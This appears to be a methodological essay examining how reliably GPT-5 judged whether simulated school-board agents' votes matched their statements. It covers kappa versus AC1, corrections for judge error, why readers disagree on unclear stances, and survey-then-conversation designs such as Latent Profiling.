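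The appendix reports neither kappa for this task nor each side's share of Yes answers, which is needed to calculate it. The labels probably lean towards Yes, since a statement only has to be compatible with the vote to count as consistent. The twelve scores from the simulations average about 0.70, so GPT-5 seems to have labelled about 70% of votes consistent. If both sides also answered Yes 70% of the time in the validation sample, kappa would be 0.32.

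Merrill and Srivastava describe the alignment between GPT-5 and the readers as substantial. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, "substantial" means 0.61 to 0.80, above "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), as listed in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. A match rate of 0.714 between two raters using Yes and No cannot be "substantial" on this scale, because kappa can then be at most about 0.47, whatever the shares of Yes answers. Merrill and Srivastava presumably meant the word in its everyday sense.

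The skew also affects how well the judge detects inconsistent votes. Suppose GPT-5 and the readers each answer Yes on 80 votes out of 100 and agree on about 71. They must both answer Yes on about 66 votes and both answer No on about 6, so GPT-5 finds only about 6 of the 20 votes that the readers consider inconsistent. A program that always answered Yes would agree with the readers more often than GPT-5 does, on 80 votes, but would find no inconsistent votes.

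### Gwet's AC1 and its critics

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, which statisticians often call the kappa paradox. Merrill and Srivastava found this when they tested whether their software had linked the same speaker across videos. Pairs of workers gave identical answers 83.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.263. The researchers attribute the low kappa largely to 80.3% of the answers being Yes.

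The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates expected agreement differently. For Yes and No labels, the estimate is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of Yes answers. It peaks at 0.50 when the labels are balanced and falls as they become more skewed. At 80% Yes it is 0.32, so a match rate of 0.714 gives an AC1 of about 0.58, compared with a kappa of 0.11.

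According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as though raters had assigned every one at random. Most raters are not guessing most of the time. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which multiple raters chose between two labels, and AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 for small samples with skewed labels, which may well describe the stance-vote task. Zhang and colleagues also chose AC1 because their annotators' ratings clustered at the top of a five-point scale. When those annotators rated how human-like the queries were, they gave identical ratings 72.9% of the time, and AC1 was 0.670.

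The same ratings can show different levels of agreement depending on the coefficient used. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. On the Landis and Koch scale, the kappa of 0.630 was "substantial" agreement and the AC1 of 0.885 was "almost perfect". But that scale was meant for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1 or comparing AC1 directly with kappa.

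Vach and Gerke, whom *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites, argue that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it measures something other than kappa does and doesn't repair it. Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa's behaviour on skewed samples, pointing out that any measure has trouble showing high reliability when the subjects are nearly all alike. The same applies to the simulated meetings. If 47 of 50 votes are consistent, the three inconsistent ones can't show whether GPT-5 can recognise inconsistency, and a low or unstable kappa is a reasonable sign of that.

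The next table assumes that GPT-5 and the readers answer Yes equally often. It varies only that rate and keeps the match rate at 0.714.

| Share of Yes answers | Kappa | AC1 | Readers' No votes that GPT-5 also labels No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 71% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 52% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 86% | −0.17 | 0.62 | 0% |

AC1 rises down the table as GPT-5's ability to find inconsistent votes disappears. It is highest in the last row, where GPT-5 and the readers never agree that a vote is inconsistent. For a researcher who wants to catch agents that vote against their own words, kappa is more informative than AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language annotation, notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report both. It would be even better to report the four counts behind them: how often both sides answered Yes,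 how often both answered No, and how often they split in each direction. Anyone could calculate every coefficient from those counts.

### How the judge's errors change the scores

Errors by the judge also change the stance-vote scores, and by a predictable amount if its error rates are known. Sensitivity is the share of truly consistent votes that the judge labels consistent. Specificity is the share of truly inconsistent votes that it labels inconsistent. For this purpose, "truly" means as human readers would judge them. The score the judge reports is then, on average:

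observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the consistent votes that the judge correctly marks as consistent, and the second adds the inconsistent votes that it wrongly marks as consistent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

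Merrill and Srivastava don't report GPT-5's sensitivity or specificity. The simplest assumption is that the two are equal, which makes each 0.714, the match rate. A simulation with 60% consistent votes would then score 0.60 × 0.714 + 0.40 × 0.286, or about 0.54, and one with 90% would score about 0.67. The real difference of 30 points shrinks to 13 because the judge passes some inconsistent votes, which are more common in the worse simulation, and rejects some consistent votes, which are more common in the better one.

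Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that errors of this kind make the raw score too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is 0.50 for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, and 0.75 for one with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

Comparisons between simulations are reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same for each. Suppose agents with and without action tags are both truly consistent in 80% of votes. Suppose also that GPT-5 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.714 on untagged transcripts, but that tags help it recognise support, giving it a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on tagged ones. The untagged agents would score about 63% and the tagged agents 78%, a difference of 15 points between equally consistent agents. Measuring the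 judge's errors separately on tagged and untagged transcripts would prevent this mistake, but the validation study does not separate them.

### Why equal error rates cannot explain the highest scores

The reported scores suggest that GPT-5's errors were not symmetric. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.714, it would wrongly reject 28.6% of consistent votes on average, so even a simulation in which every vote was consistent would average only 0.714. Yet untuned LLaMA with tags scored 0.925, and four other settings also scored above 0.714.

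A score based on very few votes could exceed this limit by luck, but luck is a less convincing explanation when five of the twelve settings exceed it. If luck is not the cause, either GPT-5 tends to answer Yes, with a sensitivity well above 0.714 and a lower specificity, or it judged the simulated votes more accurately than the validation examples, perhaps because the votes were easier to judge.

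If GPT-5 leans towards Yes, the score of 0.925 is hard to interpret. Suppose readers considered 60% of the validation examples consistent. GPT-5's sensitivity must be at least 0.925 to produce that score, and the published match rate of 0.714 then limits its specificity to about 0.40. If its sensitivity is 0.925 and its specificity is 0.40, the score means that every vote was consistent. If its sensitivity is 1.00, the same match rate implies a specificity of about 0.29, and the score means that only about 74% of votes were consistent.

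However, the judge's leaning towards Yes doesn't explain the lowest scores. A judge with a specificity of 0.40 passes 60% of inconsistent votes, so it would give a score of about 0.60 even to a simulation with no consistent votes. Untuned Qwen without tags scored only 0.312. If the judge's error rates were the same for every simulation, its sensitivity would have to be at least 0.925 and its specificity at least 0.688 to produce both the highest and lowest scores. Those minimums are compatible with a match rate of 0.714 only if readers found at most about 11% of the validation examples consistent, which seems very unlikely given how easily a vote can count as consistent.

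The conflict has several possible explanations. If the true match rate is near the top of its interval, at around 0.84, one pair of error rates could fit after all. Qwen's low score might be partly noise, or GPT-5 may have counted unclear votes as inconsistent in the simulations even though the validation study left them out. I think the most likely explanation is that GPT-5's error rates differed between simulations, because the models write so differently. If so, we can't use a single match rate to adjust the whole table of scores.

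### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

When the error rates are known and stable, the formula can be reversed to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to automatic judges. If the judge is right 71.4% of the time on both consistent and inconsistent votes, the estimator corrects an observed consistency rate of 0.67 to 0.90. But it corrects 0.925 to 1.49, and no simulation can have 149% of its votes consistent. This is another sign that it is wrong to assume the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of vote.

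The estimator divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that answers Yes equally often whether or not a vote is consistent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every sampling error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires at minimum that the judge do better than random guessing. If GPT-5 and the readers answer Yes equally often, J equals kappa. If both answered Yes 80% of the time, J would be only 0.11, and a one-point error in the observed score would become an error of about nine points in the corrected score.

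*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies automatic judges for agents that carry out customer transactions. In one batch the judge reported no failures, and the study's correction could recover nothing from that zero. The study concludes that, without independent human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate. The same caution applies to a simulated board that scores 100% for consistency, if nobody has shown that the judge can recognise an inconsistent vote.

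Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate, which includes error in the observed score and in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. With only 50 labelled examples, that uncertainty is large. Suppose 25 of them are consistent and 25 are not, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.714, and GPT-5 labels an unlimited number of simulated votes. If the true rate is 0.60, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.90. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take around 450 labelled examples.

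Having people label 50 votes drawn at random from the simulation would work better than using GPT-5, because the share they called consistent would have a standard error of only 0.07. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.854, even when the judge's labels are free and unlimited and the true rate is 0.50, the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition, though the strongest, including Claude-Opus-4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge is worth using therefore depends on the task. GPT-5 might well meet the condition for detecting vote attempts, where it matched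 readers about 90% of the time.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. Suppose readers label 50 votes from a simulation and find 70% consistent. GPT-5 labels 74% of the same 50 votes consistent, but only 66% of all the votes in the simulation. The 50 votes therefore seem slightly more consistent than the votes as a whole, so the researchers lower the human figure. PPI++ multiplies the 8-point difference by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate falls from 70% to about 67%. If the judge's labels don't help predict the readers' labels, the best weight is zero and the estimate stays at 70%.

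How much this helps depends on how closely the judge and the readers agree. If both answer Yes equally often and the judge's labels are unlimited, the best weight equals kappa, and the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to kappa squared. At a kappa of 0.43, the variance falls by about 18%, as if the readers had labelled 61 votes instead of 50. At a kappa of 0.11, it falls by only about 1%.

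PPI++ would need a separate human-labelled sample for each of Merrill and Srivastava's twelve settings, because it assumes that the labelled votes are typical of the simulation being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of consistent votes to differ between the labelled sample and the simulation, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. One sample could then serve all twelve settings, which would save a lot of labelling. But the conflict between the LLaMA and Qwen scores gives some reason to doubt that GPT-5's error rates were the same in all of them.

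*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of the correction with an accurate judge. The researchers used a model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Against human labels, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. J was therefore about 0.84, high enough for a stable correction across 65,704 pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent, and redrew the judge's error rates each time. Researchers who simulate meetings could likewise resample whole meetings.

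All the labelled pairs in the same study involved reviews by AI, so the researchers had to assume that the judge made the same errors when comparing two human reviewers. They call this assumption plausible but untested. Using Merrill and Srivastava's mixture of real and simulated excerpts to correct their scores would raise a similar problem.

All of these corrections treat the human answer as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that readers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and they leave genuine disagreement for future work. This assumption is reasonable when readers are judging whether a vote took place. In the stance-vote task, however, readers could answer that the evidence was insufficient. Dropping those answers limits the estimate to the clearer votes, and correcting GPT-5's errors would not settle how to count the rest.

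## Why unclear positions lower agreement

Merrill and Srivastava name three things that can make a vote hard to judge: an implicit stance, partial evidence and procedural context. They don't count how many of the 50 examples had each problem. Any of these can make even attentive readers disagree, as some invented votes illustrate.

### Votes that divide careful readers

A school board is again debating whether to bring its youngest pupils back into classrooms. One member, Prewitt, speaks three times, each time to ask a question, and then votes yes. She asks who will take a class when its teacher falls ill, what the extra cleaning will cost, and whether the school nurse has seen the plan.

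Three readers could judge Prewitt's vote differently without misreading anything. One could answer Yes, because a supporter has good reason to check that a plan will work. Another could answer No, because all three questions are about possible problems, and people who like a plan usually mention something good about it. A third could answer Unclear, because a question isn't a position. If Prewitt had voted no, the first reader might well still answer Yes, and the second would switch from No to Yes.

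Members of simulated meetings may often speak without making their positions clear. In the school-board excerpt that Merrill and Srivastava publish, seven of the twelve turns contain a question, and no member says outright whether the children should return. The prompts seem to encourage questions. The sample prompt for the board's chair includes a question frequency of about 60% and an instruction to ask questions often.

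Readers can also disagree when they see only part of what an agent said. Marsh opposes the same motion early on because the classrooms are badly ventilated. Half an hour later he hears that the repairs will be finished in time, says he can now support the motion, and votes yes. But the reader sees only three of his turns: two complaints about air quality and a question about buses. The natural answer is No, but Unclear is also defensible because the reader knows that Marsh may have said more. Even Yes is possible, since his complaints were about the building, not reopening itself.

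If Marsh spoke twelve times and the researchers picked three turns at random, they would leave out his decisive remark 75% of the time. Some real members speak far more often. The chair of the Albemarle board took 3,343 turns in 32 recorded meetings, or roughly a hundred per meeting, though many of them were procedural. The readers also saw only the speaker's own turns, so they would read a remark like "I agree with that" without seeing what "that" referred to.

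The third member, Dunmore, has argued all evening for reopening. A staff report is late, so a colleague moves to table the motion, which on an American board means setting it aside. Dunmore votes to table it. A reader could answer No, because she asked for an early return and then voted for delay. A reader could also answer Yes, because she may expect the motion to fail tonight but pass once everyone has the report. Unclear is reasonable too, because she never mentioned tabling.

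A reader could also answer Yes by mistake, after seeing a "yes" vote under the heading of reopening and not noticing that the vote was to postpone. Votes to postpone could easily occur in the data, since "I move to table this item" is the sample sentence for one of the school board's action tags. The word "table" can also mislead, because in New Zealand, home of the Waipā council, tabling a document usually means presenting it.

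### Where "compatible" overlaps with "unclear"

Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. A judgment about a vote resembles natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes the usual labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it may be true but is uncertain. In the stance-vote task, the premise is the member's statements, and the hypothesis is that she would vote as she did.

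Merrill and Srivastava's scheme has no separate category for neutral cases. Prewitt's questions are "compatible" with her vote, which points to Yes, but they also give little evidence of her stance, which points to Unclear. A reader who follows the instructions exactly can choose either answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) gave raters a slider that ran from definitely not true on the left to definitely true on the right, with "consistent with but not necessarily true" in the exact middle. Under Merrill and Srivastava's wording, a reader can count that middle position as a full Yes.

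The choice between Yes and Unclear affects the results because the researchers dropped every Unclear answer before they compared labels. Suppose two readers answer Unclear about Prewitt and one answers Yes. Only the Yes remains, and under the rule as Merrill and Srivastava state it, a single remaining answer is a unique majority. A vote that most readers found unclear would then enter the majority comparison as consistent. If GPT-5 had labelled it inconsistent, the researchers would record that GPT-5 disagreed with the majority, even though only one reader had called the vote consistent.

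A narrower instruction could prevent this: answer Yes only if the statements make the recorded vote more likely than the opposite vote. Polite remarks would then be Unclear whichever way the member voted. Readers would still disagree about what Prewitt meant by her questions, but no longer about which answer the instructions required.

Researchers in language inference have argued about how strict such instructions should be, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount. Zaenen and colleagues wanted the task definition to state which kinds of inference count. Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people and include the inferences they make in practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sided with Manning and kept their own instructions light. Light instructions make sense for researchers studying how people ordinarily understand language. That goal is a weaker reason to let two answers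 overlap, because the overlap adds disagreement without revealing anything about how people read.

### Careless slips and evenly split cases

Readers also make plain mistakes, and taking a majority should remove many of them. Suppose each of three readers independently matches GPT-5's label with probability 0.725 on every case, about the published rate. The majority matches if all three readers match or exactly two do:

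0.725³ + 3 × 0.725² × 0.275 = 0.381 + 0.434 ≈ 0.81

The majority therefore matches GPT-5 about 81% of the time, nine percentage points more often than a single reader does. If each reader answered Unclear at random 30% of the time and the researchers dropped those answers, the majority would still match about 81% of the time.

Suppose instead that half the cases are clear and half are evenly split. A single reader matches GPT-5 on 95% of the clear cases and 50% of the split ones, which is still 72.5% overall. The majority matches on 99% of the clear cases but only 50% of the split ones, or about 75% overall. Adding readers would hardly help, because each reader is equally likely to say Yes or No on the split cases, so the majority of any odd number of readers would still match GPT-5 on half of them.

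Majority voting can also lower the match rate. If only 20% of readers agree with GPT-5 about a case, a single reader matches it 20% of the time, but a majority of three does so only about 10% of the time. This is because a reader who sides with GPT-5 is usually outvoted. In the last row of the table, 30% of the cases are like this and the rest are clear.

| Chance that a reader matches GPT-5 | Single reader | Majority of three | Cases where all three readers agree |
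|---|---|---|---|
| 0.725 on every case | 72.5% | 81.5% | 40% |
| 0.95 on half, 0.50 on half | 72.5% | 74.6% | 55% |
| 0.95 on 70%, 0.20 on 30% | 72.5% | 72.6% | 76% |

The published rates, 0.728 for single readers and 0.714 for majorities, are closest to the last two rows. They don't rule out the first row, since its 0.815 is only about 1.6 standard errors above the published majority rate. The last two rows also wouldn't explain why readers split or sided against GPT-5. The instructions may have overlapped, GPT-5 may have read more of the meeting, or it may have misread the votes.

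The readers' individual answers would be much more informative. All three readers would agree on about 40% of cases if slips were the only problem, and on 76% if most readers disagreed with GPT-5 on a minority of cases. With 50 examples, the standard error of that share is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Of the other tasks, only the agenda-topic task showed most of the gain expected from taking the majority of readers' judgments. If readers' errors were independent, the match rate for vote attempts would rise from 0.893 for single readers to about 0.97 for majorities, but the published majority rate is 0.900. For responsiveness, it would rise from 0.773 to about 0.87, but the published rate is 0.800. Whether a vote took place seldom depends on anyone's implicit stance, so a missing gain is not a reliable sign of unclear positions.

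### Disagreement that more readers do not remove

Three labels per case are too few to show whether people really disagree about it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs of short sentences from each of five inference datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair. After they removed unreliable workers and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement were noise around one true answer, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve. For each pair, the researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. About 20% of the pairs had a second cluster containing more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-back ratings better, so the extra clusters were not accidents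 of the sample. In one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, though, so the results aren't evidence that every label is a matter of taste.

The researchers also converted the slider ratings into category labels and compared the majority label for each pair with the one originally published. The labels matched for 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset, so even a large group's majority label can often differ from that of an earlier, smaller group. Some of the disagreement may come from converting the ratings into categories.

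Nie and colleagues (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per example for a dataset called ChaosNLI. They chose examples from two well-known inference datasets on which only three of the five original labels agreed. Such a split is ambiguous evidence of how much people disagree. If 90% of people would give an example the same label, five readers would still split three to two about 7% of the time. If people were evenly divided between two labels, five readers would split that way 62.5% of the time.

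With 100 labels per example, researchers can tell these situations apart. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examined 450 ChaosNLI examples and treated a label as settled if at least 80% of annotators chose it. Some examples met that threshold, while others remained clearly divided. Because Nie and colleagues chose contested examples, ChaosNLI can't show how common such division is in ordinary text, let alone in votes.

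### Reading a stance in meeting transcripts

Inference datasets mostly use short sentences that stand alone. Stance detection, the task of identifying a speaker's position, is closer to judging a vote. One widely used dataset is the set of tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled for the SemEval-2016 competition. Stance datasets more commonly label a text as for, against or neutral towards a topic such as "gun control", but some use a complete proposal, such as "We should disband NATO". Judging a vote requires a complete proposal, because a member can favour reopening and still oppose the particular motion.

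Kanganis and Keith (2025), in *Op-Fed*, labelled 1,044 sentences from transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, recorded between 1977 and 2008. They first tried to label stance in one step but found it hard to weigh everything at once, so they divided the work into five questions. Annotators decided whether a sentence expressed an opinion and whether it concerned monetary policy, and recorded how much surrounding text they had needed to tell. They then decided whether the sentence entailed the statement "We should tighten monetary policy", contradicted it, was neutral or was ambiguous, and again recorded how much context they had needed. A sentence that takes no side therefore had a different label from one whose side the annotator couldn't determine, a distinction missing from the stance-vote task.

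The three annotators were economics students who attended two training sessions and worked through 20 examples together. Their agreement on stance was still only 0.55 by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The sample may exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers chose sentences that a model was uncertain about, and agreement on the opinion question fell with each new batch.

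In the transcripts, a short extract can easily leave a speaker's position unclear. Kanganis and Keith estimate that 65% of instances needed context beyond the sentence. For example, to understand "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal", a reader had to go back ten turns, to where a colleague had suggested raising interest rates. Three earlier turns by the speaker who agreed might never have mentioned the suggestion.

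Positions were also rare. Only 15 of 200 randomly sampled sentences expressed one on monetary policy. The transcripts average about 3.3 sentences per turn, so three turns hold about ten sentences. If positions were spread randomly, 46% of such extracts would contain none. School boards may differ, and turns from just before a vote should be more revealing, but a reader given a page with three turns could often have to guess the speaker's position.

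Kanganis and Keith also tested GPT-5, the model that judged the simulated votes. Even after they removed the sentences labelled ambiguous, GPT-5 classified only 47% of stances correctly without training examples. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 59%. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 61%. Individual annotators scored between 79% and 89%, though each had helped to set the majority label used as the answer. This task was harder than deciding whether a vote fits an agent's statements, because it involved three possible labels and technical language. But the results give some support to the possibility that GPT-5 misread implicit positions, rather than the readers disagreeing widely about them. Newer models may well do better.

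Low agreement between a person and a model doesn't show that the cases are unclear. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had GPT-OSS-120B label what agents were doing at each step of a task and compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.43 across the nine behaviour types for which they could calculate it, including 0.11 for grounding, 0.14 for reasoning, 0.22 for planning and 0.43 for retrieval.

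Because only one person annotated the steps, these figures don't show whether a disagreement came from an indeterminate step or from an error by the person or the model. Some of the counts suggest that the person and the model applied different standards. The person found memory-related behaviour in 13 steps and planning in 11, while the model found no memory-related behaviour and found planning in 22 steps.

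Adding more automatic judges would not settle the matter either, because a panel of models could be nearly unanimous about Prewitt's vote and still disagree with most readers. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models whether a reply would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion online. The models' agreement with the posters' own verdicts was low (kappa between 0.079 and 0.178), and they agreed considerably more with one another than with people. Some of the gap was probably unavoidable, because the posters knew what they thought and the models had only the text.

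### What to do with the unclear cases

Merrill and Srivastava dropped the unclear answers when validating GPT-5 as a judge, then applied it to every vote. This is a reasonable way to test whether GPT-5 can recognise an obvious contradiction, but it can overstate how often GPT-5 matches readers across all the votes. Suppose GPT-5 matches readers on 95% of clear cases and 50% of unclear ones, and 40% of the votes in a simulation are unclear. Agreement across all the votes would be only 77%, but validation would show 95% if readers recognised and dropped every unclear case.

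Forcing readers to choose between Yes and No keeps every case but hides why they disagree. If 100 readers all think either answer about Prewitt is reasonable and pick one at random, they will split about evenly. Another 100 readers with firm opinions would split the same way if half of them said Yes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with a "response set", in which each reader selects every answer that seems reasonable. With a response set, readers in the first group would select both answers and readers in the second would select only one, so researchers could tell the groups apart.

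Response sets make scoring harder because researchers have to decide what counts as a match. If a judge gets credit for any answer in the reader's set, it can't be wrong on vague cases, where the set contains both answers. If 40% of the sets contain both, a judge that labels at random would score 70% on average. Researchers would have to report the share of such cases next to the match rate.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose keeping the full spread of labels and letting users decide how to treat contested cases. A vote that 60% of readers find consistent would then count as 0.6 instead of Yes. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this with ChaosNLI, comparing the probability a model assigns to each label with the share of people who chose it. A judge can then score well by splitting its probability between labels when people disagree.

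Estimating the share of readers who answer Yes takes more than three readers, because three people who are each as likely to say Yes as No will still all agree a quarter of the time. With 100 readers per vote, the estimate has a standard error of at most five points, but 50 votes then need 5,000 labels instead of 150. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid $0.30 for 20 ratings, so 5,000 labels would cost about $75 at their rate. Labeling votes takes longer and should pay more, but money is probably not the main obstacle. A larger problem is that an average score of 0.70 could mean either that all readers found the same 70% of votes consistent or that every vote divided readers 70 to 30.

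Researchers can't use the judge's confidence in place of more readers. Kanganis and Keith asked models to state their confidence when judging whether each sentence expressed an opinion. GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

Showing more context should help in a case like Marsh's, where one missing remark settles the question, but it may help less with Prewitt. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge inferences from single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. People broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking when they saw only the words. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it didn't involve picnicking, while others stayed neutral.

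The researchers call this experiment exploratory because longer texts also tire people. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than gather them into separate groups, and the evidence for separate groups was stronger for sentences than for words. It was not significantly stronger for paragraphs than for sentences. The experiment tested how people interpret everyday sentences, so it doesn't show that readers would be better off without a member's decisive remark.

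Context also takes time to read. The average Albemarle transcript has 18,570 words, so reading one to judge a single vote takes well over an hour. A quicker option is to show everything the member said about the motion, each remark she was answering, and the exact wording of the vote. In the simulations, where turns are short, this would often fit on a page.

The last proposal is to have a reader judge Prewitt's stance before the researchers compare it with her vote. The reader sees her questions but not her vote, and decides whether Prewitt seems to be for the motion, against it or neither, or whether it is impossible to tell. The instructions then no longer need the word "compatible", and knowing that Prewitt voted yes can't lead the reader to find support in her questions.

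Labelling turns this way takes more work. Kanganis and Keith's annotators spent an average of 50 seconds on each sentence across the five questions. At 50 seconds a turn, three readers labelling three turns for each of 50 votes would need about six hours in total. The annotators' moderate agreement suggests that readers would still disagree about implicit positions, though the researchers could at least see where.

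Simply comparing stance with vote would go wrong on Dunmore, whose stance is "for" and who also votes "yes", but on a motion to table. Readers should also be asked whether a yes vote would pass, defeat or delay the proposal. If it would delay the proposal, the researchers shouldn't score the vote automatically, because a supporter may have good reasons to want a delay. Adding this question seems the best remedy for checking stance against votes, provided that readers also see all the member's remarks on the motion. Their answers would show whether they disagreed about what the member thought or about what the vote meant.

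## Experiments that record the agent's position beforehand

Readers disagree about Prewitt's vote because they must infer her stance from three questions. Researchers can avoid this by asking an agent for its position before the meeting starts. If Tolland rates its agreement with "We should reopen the classrooms" 5 out of 5 and then votes no, readers can see the conflict without interpreting its remarks about remote lessons.

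When an agent votes on the same proposal it was asked about earlier, it is obvious which vote fits its answer. To judge whether a conversation or a decision about money fits the answer, researchers have to rely on a theory of how people behave.

### Surveys followed by conversations

Mooney and colleagues call their version of this design Latent Profiling. They chose nine statements at three levels of contentiousness, from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Taxes help to meet the needs of society." For each statement, they created 4,800 agents by combining an American region, an age group, a gender, a type of neighbourhood and a level of education with one of five instructions about the topic. One instruction was blank, and the other four leaned mildly or strongly for or against the statement. A strong instruction might be that the agent likes Pepsi and abhors Coca-Cola.

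In the survey, each agent rated its agreement with the statement from 1 to 5, which gave its preference. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it, and the number of yes answers was its openness score.

Next, the researchers paired agents with different combinations of preference, openness and instruction. One agent opened by asking whether the other thought the statement was true, and each could speak up to five times. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored their agreement after every turn, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The researchers analysed only the final score.

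They checked these scores against six patterns from research on human attitudes and persuasion. They tested nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

| Expected pattern | What a model must show to pass | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as preferences diverge | A significant negative correlation | 5 of 9 |
| Strong instructions polarise | Higher agreement between like-minded agents and lower agreement between opposed ones | 1 of 9 |
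| A shared dislike unites a pair | Pairs who both answered 1 agree more than pairs who answered 2 and 5, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5 | 0 of 9 |
| The topic makes no difference when preferences match | No significant difference between levels of contentiousness | 0 of 9 |
| Openness raises agreement | A significant positive correlation | 7 of 9 |
| Closed-minded, opposed pairs agree least | The least open pairing scores below every other pairing | 1 of 9 |

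The detailed results come from Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the nine models. Agreement averaged 3.76 when two agents had given the same rating and 1.90 when one had answered 1 and the other 5, so the survey predicted the conversation to some extent. But agreement averaged 4.8 when both agents had answered 5 and only 2.6 when both had answered 1. Strong instructions raised agreement between opposed agents by 0.20, although they should have lowered it. Among opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most. Mooney and colleagues conclude that agents can look human on average without being coherent.

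### What a failed test means

A model can fail the test because its agents are incoherent, because people don't behave as the theory predicts, or because the agreement scores are wrong.

Some of the published conversations suggest Qwen3-32B's scores are wrong. Two agents had each rated "Spring is better than Fall" a 1, meaning they preferred fall. One said "Nah, Fall's the best," and the other replied "Absolutely not. Spring's just muddy and full of sneezes." Most readers would say they agree, but Qwen3-32B gave them a 2 after every turn. It gave two opponents of immigration a 2 and then three 1s, although both said that immigrants take jobs or hurt the economy. Yet two agents who preferred mountains to beaches scored 4 and then 5.

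The judge may have mistaken disagreement with the statement for disagreement with the other agent. It saw at most the last three remarks from each agent, so it may not have seen the opening question and could have read "Absolutely not" as a reply to the other agent. Because the same judge scored all nine models, this error could explain why none of them passed the test of shared dislike. It could also explain some of the failures on contentiousness, since Mooney and colleagues illustrate that finding with the mountain lovers and the opponents of immigration.

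Reversing the statements would be a simple check. The same two agents would presumably both answer 5 to "Fall is better than Spring" and so become a pair who share a liking. If their score then rose, the wording would be the cause, since their opinions would not have changed.

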